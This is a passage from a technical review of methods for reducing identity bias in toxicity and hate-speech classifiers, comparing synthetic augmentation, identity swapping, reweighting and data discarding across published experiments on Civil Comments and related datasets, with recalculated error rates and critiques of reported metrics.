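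At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues had instead added 69,000 synthetic examples, many built from templates like the one about selfish people and blankets, to about 90,000 public ones. On real user text, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551 (a perfect ranking scores 1). Also adding 60,000 labeled texts from real users raised it to 0.843. The synthetic examples reduced the bias, but the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

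Hand-written examples can also create a new skew. An early OpenAI model flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. All 21 came from a published dataset of hand-written examples.

Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, combined swapping with reweighting for developers who cannot retrain the classifiers they use. They trained a small random forest on 34 scores from three existing classifiers, one of them Detoxify. The procedure had several steps:

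- A language model rewrote each training text for the other identities in its category, changing related details as well, so that a Muslim friend at a mosque became a Hindu friend at a temple. Every version kept the original label, so all identities in a category had the same toxic share.
- A second language model looked for rewrites that no longer made sense or no longer fitted their label. It objected, for instance, to a harmless question about LGBTQ+ bars that had become a question about "straight" bars. After manual review, they removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts.
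- They trained a first version of the forest on the original texts and measured its average score for each identity, separately for safe and unsafe texts.
- They then drew extra training examples, mostly from the identities whose safe texts scored too high or whose unsafe texts scored too low, and trained the final version.

The last step differs from independence weighting because the extra examples depend on the model's errors and not on each identity's toxic share.

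The variance of scores between variants of the same text was 66% lower for hate and 62% lower for violence in the final version than in the first. On the original test texts, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence. On rewritten texts, it rose by about 14% for hate and 11 to 13% for violence (the paper gives two slightly different figures for each). Some individual scores fell and others rose. The score for a question about advice for someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, and the score for a request for a threatening letter to Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94.

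These results do not separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the extra examples, because the first version had neither. The rewritten test texts also came from the same procedure as the training texts, which probably makes the final version look better than it is. The method also needs careful tuning, since the variance for safe texts fell by 30% when the extra safe examples had a weight of 1 but rose by 388% when they had a weight of 0.1.

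### Later work on generated text and language-model classifiers

Language models can now write as many examples as a developer wants, but the examples may be too similar. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) compared human and generated toxic text as training data for models that rewrite toxic comments politely. Every model trained on generated text did worse than the one trained on human text. Qwen3-32B, one of the language models that generated the text, used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human data.

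This matters more when a scheme needs more text. *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024) proposes generating examples until every group is as large as the largest. If the groups were the four cells of the Civil Comments data, this would require about 324,000 generated comments, more than the 269,038 real ones. Matching each identity's toxic share to the overall share takes far fewer, as with the 4,620 Wikipedia passages.

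Newer versions of counterfactual augmentation are meant to keep the rewrites realistic. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) argues that simple swaps reduce fluency because the resulting text ignores the social context of gender. Its method filters out poor rewrites using a measure of uncertainty about their meaning. *CoBA* (2025) extends augmentation to several misleading correlations at once, including ones involving gender. Neither method was designed for toxicity classifiers.

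Classifiers based on large language models still treat identities differently, though sometimes the error is missed hate rather than a false alarm. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) changed only the identity in hateful template sentences. This changed the verdict for 10.5% of the templates with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. The clearest gap was that Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same sentences about other groups. Adding harmless comments about women, as Dixon and colleagues did for "gay", would probably make that gap worse. Hy4 would instead need more examples of hate against women.

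If the only problem is that a group is too rare in the training data, adding more text from that group may be enough. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters for image-generation prompts in standard American English and five other varieties of English. One filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. Retraining its architecture on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the bias. Most of the gain came from balancing the dialects, and little from group DRO, which puts extra emphasis on the worst-performing group. Every prompt in their collection existed in all six varieties, so dialect and toxicity were unrelated from the start. In web comments, mentions of "gay" or "Muslim" are correlated with toxicity, so balancing the groups alone would not be enough.

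## Measured error gaps and accuracy after balancing

Unlike independence weighting, group-class balance makes half of the training comments toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, an ideal classifier would then flag more comments, miss fewer toxic ones and have equal error rates across groups. Real classifiers trained this way also flag more comments and miss fewer toxic ones, but their error rates have still differed across groups. Whether these gaps shrink or grow can depend on how researchers measure them.

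### Four equal cells of Civil Comments

Reichert and colleagues tested group-class balance on a random half of Civil Comments. They trained several simple classifiers twice, once on 721,950 comments in their original proportions and once on 200,000 examples, with 50,000 for each combination of label (toxic or not) and identity (mentioned or not). By their counts, the original training set held only about 13,500 toxic comments marked as mentioning an identity, so copies and generated text must have made up nearly three quarters of the 50,000 examples in that group. To generate text, they wrote templates, inserted identity terms or slurs, and had a neural network paraphrase the results.

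Every classifier had the same test set of 180,487 comments, which kept their original proportions. The LSTM in the table is a neural network that processes words in order, while the other three classifiers use only how often each word occurs.

| Classifier | Training data | AUC | F1 | False-positive figure (identity / other) | False-negative figure (identity / other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.03 |
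| Logistic regression | Equal cells | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Two-layer network | Original | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.03 |
| Two-layer network | Equal cells | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Three-layer network | Original | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
| Three-layer network | Equal cells | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| LSTM | Original | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.03 |
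| LSTM | Equal cells | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.03 / 0.01 |

Reichert and colleagues call the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but the numbers don't fit the usual definitions. If the original two-layer network missed at most 8% of toxic comments and flagged at most 3% of harmless ones, then at least 92% of toxic comments would score above the threshold and at least 97% of harmless ones below it. A random toxic comment would then score higher than a random harmless one at least 89% of the time (0.92 × 0.97), so the AUC would be at least 0.89, not the reported 0.76.

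The figures do make sense as shares of all comments in each group. On this reading, 8% of all comments that mention an identity were toxic ones that the network missed. The AUC also fits if Reichert and colleagues computed it from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. It is then the average of the share of toxic comments caught and the share of harmless comments let through. If the comments that nobody checked for identities count as "other", the two-layer network's AUC comes to 0.77 before balancing and 0.82 after, close to the reported 0.76 and 0.82. The same calculation comes within about 0.03 of the reported AUC for all eight classifiers. However, Reichert and colleagues describe their AUC as independent of the cut-off, which is evidence against this inference.

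Toxic comments make up 14.9% of the comments that mention an identity and 6.8% of those that do not. Dividing by these shares, or by the matching harmless shares, gives estimates of the usual error rates for the two-layer network:

| Training data | False-positive rate, identity | False-positive rate, other | False-negative rate, identity | False-negative rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5% | 1.1% | 54% | 44% |
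| Equal cells | 12.9% | 6.4% | 33% | 29% |

Balancing moved both kinds of error in the expected directions. But the network still made more of both on comments that mention an identity, which suggests that those comments are harder to judge. The original figures of 0.08 and 0.03 overstated the gap in missed abuse. Most of that gap arose because comments that mention an identity are toxic 2.2 times as often as other comments, so they include more abuse to miss.

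Reichert and colleagues conclude from the higher AUC that balancing improves classification. If the AUC was computed from yes-or-no decisions, a lower threshold on the original network might have raised it about as much. In the earlier example with invented scores, group-class balance raises this kind of AUC from 0.74 to 0.84 without changing how comments rank within either group.

The two-layer network's F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.75. This F1 is probably an average of the scores for toxic and non-toxic comments, because even models with an AUC of 0.51 had an F1 of about 0.5. By the same estimates as above, the share of flagged comments that were actually toxic fell from roughly 78% to 46%, and overall accuracy fell from 95% to 91%.

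### A smaller ratio and a larger difference

Reichert and colleagues divided the error figures for comments that mention an identity by those for other comments. These ratios were between 2 and 3 before balancing and between 1 and 2.5 afterwards, and the researchers concluded that bias had fallen. For the two-layer network, the ratio of the false-positive figures fell from 3 to 1.8, but the difference between them grew from 0.02 to 0.05.

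The original network flags an estimated 35 of every 1,000 harmless comments that mention an identity and 11 of every 1,000 that don't. For the balanced network, the estimates are 129 and 64. Harmless comments that mention an identity therefore get about 25 more false alarms per 1,000 than other harmless comments before balancing, and 65 more after it.

The ratio of two groups' false-positive rates tends to fall when a classifier flags more comments. If it flags half of the harmless comments in one group, the other group's rate can be at most twice as high, and if it flags everything, the ratio is 1. In the worked example, class balance lowers the ratio from 2.7 to 1.9 even though it widens the difference between the two rates. The balanced LSTM has the lowest false-positive ratio in the table of classifiers, 1.2, but by the same estimates it flags about 28% of harmless comments that mention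 an identity and 21% of other harmless comments.

The ratio between the two groups also depends on whether one counts errors or correct decisions. The original two-layer network let through 96.5% of harmless comments that mention an identity and 98.9% of other harmless comments, a ratio of 0.98. After balancing, the shares were 87.1% and 93.6%, a ratio of 0.93, which is further from equality. The difference between the groups in percentage points is the same whether one counts errors or correct decisions.

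When errors are rare, the difference between two groups' error rates can be small even if one rate is many times the other. Rates of 1% and 0.1%, for example, differ by 0.9 percentage points, but the first is ten times the second. Readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio if a paper publishes each group's rate.

Rounding adds further doubt about the ratio. A figure printed as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the two-layer network's original ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 7. After balancing, the ratio lies between 1.6 and 2.1, so it may not have fallen. The difference certainly grew, because it was at most 0.03 before balancing and at least 0.04 afterwards.

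### Filling one cell at a time

Reichert and colleagues also changed one cell at a time in steps of 10,000 comments, using the two-layer network. They reduced the harmless cells and enlarged the toxic ones until each held 50,000. The AUC rose in all four cases, but the gaps between the groups behaved differently:

| Cell changed | Gap in false-positive figures | Gap in false-negative figures |
|---|---|---|
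| Harmless, identity mentioned | Slightly wider | Slightly narrower |
| Harmless, other | Marginally narrower | Marginally wider |
| Toxic, identity mentioned | Closed at 10,000 comments, then widened | Much narrower |
| Toxic, other | Narrower | About the same |

Most of these changes are expected, because a higher share of toxic examples in one group's training data leads to more false positives and fewer false negatives for that group.

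The false-positive figures were equal when the training data held 10,000 toxic comments that mention an identity. If the other three cells held 50,000 comments each, only a sixth of the comments that mention an identity were toxic, compared with half of the others. Adding 40,000 more toxic comments that mention an identity made the four cells equal in size, but the false-positive figures differed again.

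Han and colleagues had a similar result when predicting whether a tweet's author was happy or sad. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets resembled African-American English and 80% of the sad ones resembled Standard American English. Weighting both shares to 50% reduced the gap between the dialects from 31.0 to 21.5 points. Going past balance, to 40%, reduced it to 11.3 points, with slightly higher accuracy (74.5% instead of 74.0%). They picked 40% because it gave the best test results, so the gain may be smaller on new tweets. Equal cells did not produce equal errors in either experiment, so a developer could tune the target share on held-out comments.

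Reichert and colleagues compared their balanced two-layer network with Perspective on 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mention an identity. They assumed all the tweets were harmless. Perspective flagged 10.3% and the network flagged 6.9%. The researchers credit balancing for the difference, but they did not run their unbalanced network on the tweets, and the two systems also differ in their training data.

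The two classifiers made different kinds of mistakes. Perspective flagged 145 tweets that the network did not, many of them about injustice or violence, including one in memory of Holocaust victims. The network flagged 78 that Perspective did not, and most of its mistakes were friendly messages that name identities less common in its training data, such as a Ramadan greeting. Balancing on "any identity" had not given the network enough harmless examples of each identity.

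### Both schemes on biographies

Han and colleagues compared group balance and group-class balance directly, but on biographies rather than comments. Their overall gap between men and women is the root mean square of the gaps for the 28 professions, so large gaps count more.

The researchers tested each scheme both by weighting the data and by discarding some of it. Their own scheme, which they call an equal-opportunity objective, is the same as conditional balance when there are more than two labels.

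| Scheme | Method | Training texts | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Group balance | Weights | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Group balance | Discarding | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Conditional balance | Weights | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Conditional balance | Discarding | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Group-class balance | Weights | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
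| Group-class balance | Discarding | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

The dataset contains nearly as many women as men, so group balance had little to correct. The result doesn't show how group balance would affect an identity that few comments mention.

Han and colleagues present conditional balance as the best compromise, but their result for it comes from discarding data, while their main table shows the other schemes with weights. When all schemes use weights, group-class balance has an error gap 6.5 points smaller than conditional balance and is only 1 point less accurate. When all discard data, conditional balance has a smaller gap and higher accuracy than group-class balance, probably because group-class balance leaves only 5,000 texts.

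The accuracy losses also depend on how Han and colleagues chose their models. They tuned the ordinary classifier for accuracy, but for the balanced ones they set a minimum accuracy and took the model with the smallest error gap among those above it. Some of the 7.6-point accuracy loss under group-class balance may reflect this difference in selection.

They rank the schemes by a single number, the distance to the optimum:

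distance = √[(1 − A / A_best)² + (1 − F / F_best)²]

A is a scheme's accuracy and F is 1 minus its gap. A_best and F_best are the highest values among the methods compared, so the "optimum" is a hypothetical classifier with one method's accuracy and another's gap. For conditional balance with discarding, A / A_best is 0.794 / 0.823 = 0.965 and F / F_best is 0.903 / 0.926 = 0.975, which gives a distance from the optimum of 0.043 (lower is better).

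Ordinary training has a distance score of 0.093 and group-class balance with weights has 0.092, even though ordinary training is much more accurate and group-class balance has less than half the gap. The formula treats a point of accuracy as worth about as much as a point of the gap, which few sites would choose deliberately. The scores also depend on which methods are compared. When a larger comparison included a method with a gap of 5.6 points, the scores for the same two classifiers rose to 0.110 for ordinary training but only 0.095 for group-class balance.

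### Closer comparisons on toxic comments

In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) separately changed the number of comments about each identity and the share of those comments that were toxic. They used Jigsaw's identity-labelled comments and three language models, ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa. In one version of the data, they copied comments with the identities swapped, so that all identities in a category appeared equally often, in the same contexts and with the same toxic share (about 10% for gender and religion and 20% for race). In another, they added altered copies of toxic comments until about half of the comments about each identity were toxic. A third version combined the two changes.

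The results for religion below show the gaps between marginalised and non-marginalised groups, in percentage points, and the AUC on the whole test set.

| Training data | ALBERT: AUC | ALBERT: false-positive gap | ALBERT: false-negative gap | BERT: AUC | BERT: false-positive gap | BERT: false-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.847 | 1.0 | 10.9 | 0.830 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Identities swapped | 0.848 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.837 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
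| Half toxic | 0.816 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 0.817 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Both changes | 0.803 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.810 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Swapping identities nearly closed both gaps without lowering AUC. Balancing the labels, so that half of the comments about each identity were toxic, narrowed the false-negative gap but widened the false-positive gap. Elsafoury and colleagues report that, across nine combinations of model and category, swapping improved fairness on all their measures in seven, balancing the labels in two, and doing both in five. Balancing the labels also lowered AUC. They attribute the drop to models labeling more comments toxic, but AUC depends only on how comments rank, which raising every score equally would not change. Poor examples among the altered comments are a likelier cause.

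Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that unequal numbers of comments about each identity do the most harm. But their experiment does not show that equalising the numbers alone would work, because swapping identities also equalised the toxic shares and the contexts. They also built the test set by swapping identities, so the models were tested on the same kind of swaps they had been trained on. The gaps compare identities only with each other, so a classifier that flagged comments about every religion too often could still have small gaps.

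Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, compared several kinds of weights on Civil Comments that mention ethnicity. They sorted the comments into five groups, in which between 9% and 28% of comments were toxic. They averaged accuracy over the ten combinations of group and label, and measured the error gap as the average of the largest false-positive gap and the largest false-negative gap between any two groups.

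| Method | Average accuracy over cells | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every cell | 78.1% | 12.2 |
| Independence weighting | 76.6% | 7.8 |
| Label bias correction | 75.9% | 7.0 |
| FairBatch | 77.2% | 18.9 |
| FairDRO | 77.7% | 7.1 |

Jung and colleagues call the first method "Scratch" and present it as training without a fairness constraint, but it is group-class balance. The first two rows are therefore close to a direct comparison of group-class balance and independence weighting. The gap was 4.5 points smaller with independence weighting, a large difference compared with the variation between the four training runs. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance.

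It is less certain that the second row shows pure independence weighting. Jung and colleagues write that they gave all baselines the equal-cell loss, but also that they implemented this method as Kamiran and Calders proposed it. On two datasets about people, its results almost matched those of equal-cell weighting, which would be surprising if only one of the two methods gave every cell equal weight.

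The other three methods adjust to the model's errors during training. Label bias correction changes the weights of groups that still have a gap, and FairBatch changes how many examples of each group go into a batch. FairDRO, which Jung and colleagues proposed, sets the weight of group a separately for toxic and for harmless comments:

q_a = 1/K + √(ρ/K) · (L_a − L̄) / ‖L − L̄‖

K is the number of groups, L_a is the group's error rate on comments with that label, and L̄ is the average of these error rates. The denominator is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from that average, and ρ sets the strength of the correction. With two groups, the weights are 0.5 + √ρ/2 and 0.5 − √ρ/2. They are 0.75 and 0.25 if ρ is 0.25, and 1.5 and −0.5 if ρ is 4.

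A negative weight rewards the model for mistakes on the group it handles better, so the gap can narrow partly because results for that group get worse. On these comments, allowing negative weights reduced the gap from 7.9 to 7.1 points, but the lowest accuracy in any cell fell from 67.2% to 62.9%. Independence weighting, which has no settings to tune, came almost as close to equal errors as FairDRO.

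Han and colleagues trained the same model on biographies once with group balance and once with group-class balance, but none of these experiments on comments made that comparison.

### One gap shrinks while another grows

A method can reduce the gap it targets and enlarge another. In *Advancing Equal Opportunity Fairness and Group Robustness through Group-Level Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning*, Sulaiman, Mahmoud and Roy (2025) proposed GLCS, which adds a penalty during training instead of changing the weights or the data. The penalty applies whenever a toxic comment's score does not exceed a harmless comment's by a set margin, here 0.2. In their Civil Comments experiment, they applied it to all comments together, to those that mention Christians, and to those that don't. They chose Christians because a classifier trained the ordinary way had missed the largest share of toxic comments in that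 group.

They published the accuracy in each cell, which gives these error rates at a threshold of 0.5:

| Identity | False-positive rate, ordinary | False-positive rate, GLCS | False-negative rate, ordinary | False-negative rate, GLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 6.3% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.3% |
| Female | 5.4% | 8.8% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| LGBTQ | 12.0% | 21.6% | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| Christian | 3.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 29.3% |
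| Muslim | 9.7% | 18.0% | 39.3% | 25.6% |
| Other religions | 6.5% | 11.8% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Black | 14.4% | 26.3% | 32.0% | 20.2% |
| White | 13.4% | 24.0% | 34.0% | 21.6% |

After balancing, the classifier missed fewer toxic comments and flagged more harmless ones in every group. The false-negative gap between comments about Christians and comments about Black people fell only slightly, from 9.7 to 9.1 points, while the false-positive gap grew from 10.6 to 19.8. In the test set, it wrongly flagged about 400 more comments about Black people and missed about 180 fewer toxic ones.

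Sulaiman and colleagues nevertheless report better fairness, because their measure of equal opportunity improved from 8.1 to 4.9 points. It is the gap between the average scores of toxic comments that mention Christians and those of other toxic comments, so it doesn't measure false positives. The gap also shrinks if all scores move closer together. On a dataset of face photographs, it was 2.8 points with GLCS and 5.2 after they rescaled the same model's scores without changing any rankings.

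On Civil Comments, GLCS and ordinary training had almost the same AUC, 94.53% and 94.55%. A developer might therefore have achieved much of the change in error rates by lowering the ordinary classifier's threshold, without retraining.

### Accuracy and fairness on one chart

Many methods have a setting that trades accuracy for a smaller error gap, so comparing one model per method can mislead. Researchers instead plot the accuracy and error gap of many models and discard any model if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining models form the accuracy-fairness frontier, also called a Pareto frontier.

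Three of Han and colleagues' seven classifiers remain on the frontier: group balance with weights, conditional balance with discarding, and group-class balance with weights. Moving from group balance to conditional balance lowers accuracy by 2.9 points and narrows the gap by 5.9 points. Moving on to group-class balance lowers accuracy by another 4.7 points but narrows the gap by only 2.3. Readers can see these trade-offs on the frontier but not from the distance to the optimum.

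A balancing scheme normally gives a single point on such a chart, but a developer can get a curve by raising the scheme's weights to different powers. A power of 0 gives ordinary training, 1 gives the full scheme, and 0.5 falls in between. Powers above 1 overcorrect, which helped in Han and colleagues' experiments on tweets.

Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, plotted frontiers for the same kind of tweet data and found that correcting for rare labels alone can widen the gap. In one test, 90% of the tweets were happy, and dialect and mood were linked as in Han and colleagues' data. Ordinary training gave an F-score of 0.74, averaged over the two labels, and a gap of 30 points. A method that gives the rarer label more weight and a larger safety margin raised the F-score to 0.79 but widened the gap to 38 points. Also weighting the groups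 within each label narrowed the gap to 16 points but lowered the F-score to 0.75, still slightly above ordinary training.

The choice of accuracy measure can change which models reach the frontier. Jung and colleagues average over cells so that a model giving everyone the same answer does not look both accurate and fair. But averaging over cells or labels gives rare toxic comments far more influence than they have on a real site. Balancing Reichert and colleagues' two-layer network raised the average of its accuracies on toxic and harmless comments from about 77% to 82% but lowered overall accuracy.

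## Reweighting against discarding data, and accuracy on the worst group

Whether a developer balances the data by weighting, sampling or discarding comments doesn't matter for the ideal classifier described earlier, but it can matter a lot for real networks. Once a network fits the label of every training comment, its loss on each comment is small, so weighting that loss has little effect.

### When the weights stop mattering

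Take a linear classifier with coefficients θ, and write the label y as +1 for a toxic comment and −1 for a harmless one. The margin of a comment, m = y(θ · x), is positive if the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. For large margins the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), so a comment with weight w contributes

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

Group-class balance gives toxic background comments a weight of 5.28, which has the same effect as taking 1.66 off their margins. If some θ classifies every training comment correctly, training can always reduce the loss further by scaling θ up, so the margins grow without limit. Taking 1.66 off a margin of 2 matters a great deal, but taking it off a margin of 200 hardly matters at all. In the end only the direction of θ counts, and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the comments with the smallest margins. Training therefore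 approaches the maximum-margin classifier:

θ* = the θ of length 1 that maximises minᵢ yᵢ(θ · xᵢ)

This formula does not include the weights, and duplicating a comment would not change the minimum, but discarding comments can. Suppose a classifier uses only one number per comment, the harmless comment that looks most abusive has a value of 1, and the toxic comment that looks least abusive has a value of 3. The maximum-margin cut-off is 2, whether toxic comments have a weight of 1 or 100. If the developer discards that harmless comment and the next highest value among harmless comments is 0.4, the cut-off moves to 1.7.

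*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training, as in group DRO, provided each weight settles at a value above zero. The proof is simplest for squared loss. Each training step adds some combination of the training examples to the coefficients. If there are fewer examples than coefficients, and no example is a combination of the others, only one total change of this kind fits all the labels. Every set of weights that brings the loss to zero therefore produces the same classifier. Zhai and colleagues tested this with six images of handwritten digits and 784 coefficients. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all arrived at the same coefficients.

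They proved a similar result for very wide neural networks, but only for squared loss. Toxicity classifiers normally use cross-entropy, for which the result without regularisation covers only linear models.

Regularisation, here a penalty for moving the coefficients far from their starting values, can keep the weights relevant if it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting all the training data. With squared loss, if a very wide network still gets its training loss below a small value ε despite the penalty, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most a multiple of √ε. In the digit experiment, the three methods still ended at the same point with a penalty of strength 0.1. With a strength of 10, they ended at different points and the training loss stayed above zero.

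These theorems describe the end of very long training, which real classifiers may never reach. Hill and colleagues refitted the last layer of a trained BERT model on held-out Civil Comments data and measured how far it was from the maximum-margin solution. The layer had not reached that solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The theory therefore explains why weights lose their effect as training goes on, but a developer has to test how much effect remains when training stops.

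### Larger networks and rare exceptions

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* shows the problem in image classifiers. One task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the data was split into cells by hair colour and gender. Sagawa and colleagues gave every cell equal total weight and trained networks of increasing width. The narrowest network was wrong on 25.6% of test images in its worst cell. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had lower average error, but they were wrong on more than 60% of test images in their worst cell.

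They then discarded images until the cells were equal in size, which left 3.4% of the data. A wide network trained on these images had an error of only 15.1% on its worst cell. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the narrow network trained on all the images with reweighting.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by arguing that training favours solutions that require little memorisation. A network that relies on gender to predict hair colour has to memorise only the exceptions, such as blond men, and giving them more weight does not make them harder to memorise. Discarding data leaves as many exceptions as typical cases, so relying on gender no longer saves any memorisation. In a simplified linear model with one exception per 2,001 examples, they proved that a large model's worst-cell error can be at least two thirds while a small model's stays below a quarter.

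Civil Comments is a much milder case. Labelling a comment toxic whenever it mentions an identity, and harmless otherwise, would be wrong on 38% of the training comments, and a network relying on that rule would have to memorise all of those exceptions. Labelling every comment harmless would be wrong only on the 11.3% that are toxic. A large network that memorises its training data is therefore more likely to miss toxic comments in general than to depend on identity alone.

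### Stopping before the network has memorised the data

Early stopping keeps weights and sampling useful by ending training while there is still loss for them to act on. It also makes balanced sampling somewhat like discarding. Idrissi and colleagues point out that after k draws with replacement from a cell of N comments, the network has seen on average

N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

different comments. The term (1 − 1/N)^k is the chance that all k draws miss a given comment. With equal cells, one pass over the Civil Comments training data draws about 67,260 comments from each cell. The harmless background cell contains 148,186 comments and the toxic background cell 12,731, which gives these figures:

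| Passes | Share of harmless background comments seen at least once | Average appearances of each toxic background comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 74% | 15.8 |
| 7 | 96% | 37.0 |

Balanced sampling and discarding data are less alike than Idrissi and colleagues suggest. Their best classifier with balanced sampling stopped after three passes, so it had trained on about three quarters of the harmless background comments. Discarding data would have left it only 8.6% of them, however long it trained. They write that their best model with balanced sampling for the celebrity photographs had trained on 44% of the majority images after three passes, but their formula gives 44% after one pass and more than 80% after three.

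A test with weak regularisation supports the theory better. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their model selection, considering only models with little regularisation and no early stopping. Averaged over four datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for sampling with equal cells and by 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for discarding with equal cells.

Class balancing has the same weakness. LaBonte and colleagues trained BERT on Civil Comments without early stopping, until the training loss was about 0.001. With either class sampling or class weights, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. They believe the networks overfitted the rarer group within the toxic class, because sampling repeats each of its comments so often and weighting makes each one count so much.

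### Seven methods compared on Civil Comments

Idrissi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of weighting and discarding on toxicity data. They trained BERT with each of seven methods for up to seven passes through the data. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a form of regularisation), batch size and any method-specific settings, and ran each combination five times. They picked the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data. They use "reweighting" to mean balanced sampling.

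| Method | Identity labels used in training | Comments available | Worst-group accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 269,038 | 61.3% (2.0) |
| Class reweighting | No | 269,038 | 67.5% (0.6) |
| Class subsampling | No | 61,030 | 51.2% (3.0) |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | No | 269,038 | 67.8% (1.6) |
| Group-class reweighting | Yes | 269,038 | 72.0% (1.9) |
| Group-class subsampling | Yes | 50,924 | 71.8% (1.4) |
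| Group DRO | Yes | 269,038 | 69.9% (1.2) |

When each combination of identity group and label counted equally in training, discarding four fifths of the comments did not measurably reduce accuracy on the worst group. A training pass on the remaining comments took a median of 5 minutes across the four datasets, compared with 33 for group-class reweighting. Group DRO, which adjusts its weights throughout training, did no better than keeping the combinations equal. A statistical test found no significant difference between the three methods that use identity labels.

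JTT is designed to avoid using group labels in training. It first trains an ordinary model briefly, then duplicates the training examples that this model got wrong and trains a new model on the enlarged dataset. A briefly trained model is expected to rely on easy cues, so its mistakes should be the cases where those cues mislead. On Civil Comments, JTT scored almost the same as class reweighting. One likely reason is that an ordinary model misses toxic comments far more often than it flags harmless ones, so JTT mostly raises the share of toxic comments in the training data.

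Group-class reweighting improved on ordinary training by 10.7 points and class reweighting by 6.2, but class reweighting was much more sensitive to its settings. Its five best combinations of settings ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%, while the five best for group-class reweighting were within 0.6 points of each other. A developer who tried only a few settings could easily conclude that class reweighting does not work.

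### Why class subsampling failed

Class subsampling gives toxic and harmless comments the same shares as class reweighting does, but it scored 16 points lower than reweighting and 10 points lower than ordinary training. Its five best combinations of settings all scored between 49.2% and 51.2%, so an unlucky choice of settings does not explain the result.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random discarding may remove nearly all examples from the worst cell. This can happen in the bird photographs they also used, where one cell has only 56 images, but the explanation does not fit Civil Comments. Toxic comments are the smaller class there, so the scheme keeps all of them. It also keeps about 11,600 harmless comments that mention an identity, nearly as many as the 12,731 in the group-class subset that led to 71.8%.

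The two subsets differ more in the link between identity and label. In the class-balanced subset, 61% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 40% of background comments. A network trained on only these 61,030 comments may rely on that difference more than one also trained on the other 208,000. This is a guess, and it would have to explain a very large drop.

LaBonte and colleagues dispute the advice to avoid class subsampling. In their experiments, it did harm when the larger class contained a small cell, as in the bird photographs. The harmless class in Civil Comments has no such cell, since 38% of its comments mention an identity. Class sampling and class weights were the methods that collapsed on Civil Comments in their long training runs. Until someone explains the disagreement, a developer should test class subsampling before adopting it or ruling it out.

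### Choosing among the trained models

All seven methods used identity labels in the validation data to select models, including the four that did not use them in training. Selecting by average accuracy instead caused the large drop mentioned earlier, which was 13.1 points for class reweighting and 17.2 for group-class reweighting. Using identity labels in training helped much less. When both methods had the labels for validation, group-class reweighting, which also uses them in training, beat class reweighting by 2.2 points on average and by 4.5 on Civil Comments.

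Selection by average accuracy tends to pick models that flag very little, because nearly nine in ten comments are harmless.

It may be possible to choose a balancing method without identity labels. LaBonte and colleagues chose among several forms of class balance by worst-class accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on toxic and on harmless comments. On Civil Comments, worst-group accuracy led to the same choice. Worst-class accuracy can be expected to work as a substitute only if the candidates differ mainly in how they treat the two classes. Two models with equal accuracy on harmless comments overall could still differ in how many harmless comments about Muslims they flag, and worst-class accuracy would not show the difference.

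### The cost in average accuracy

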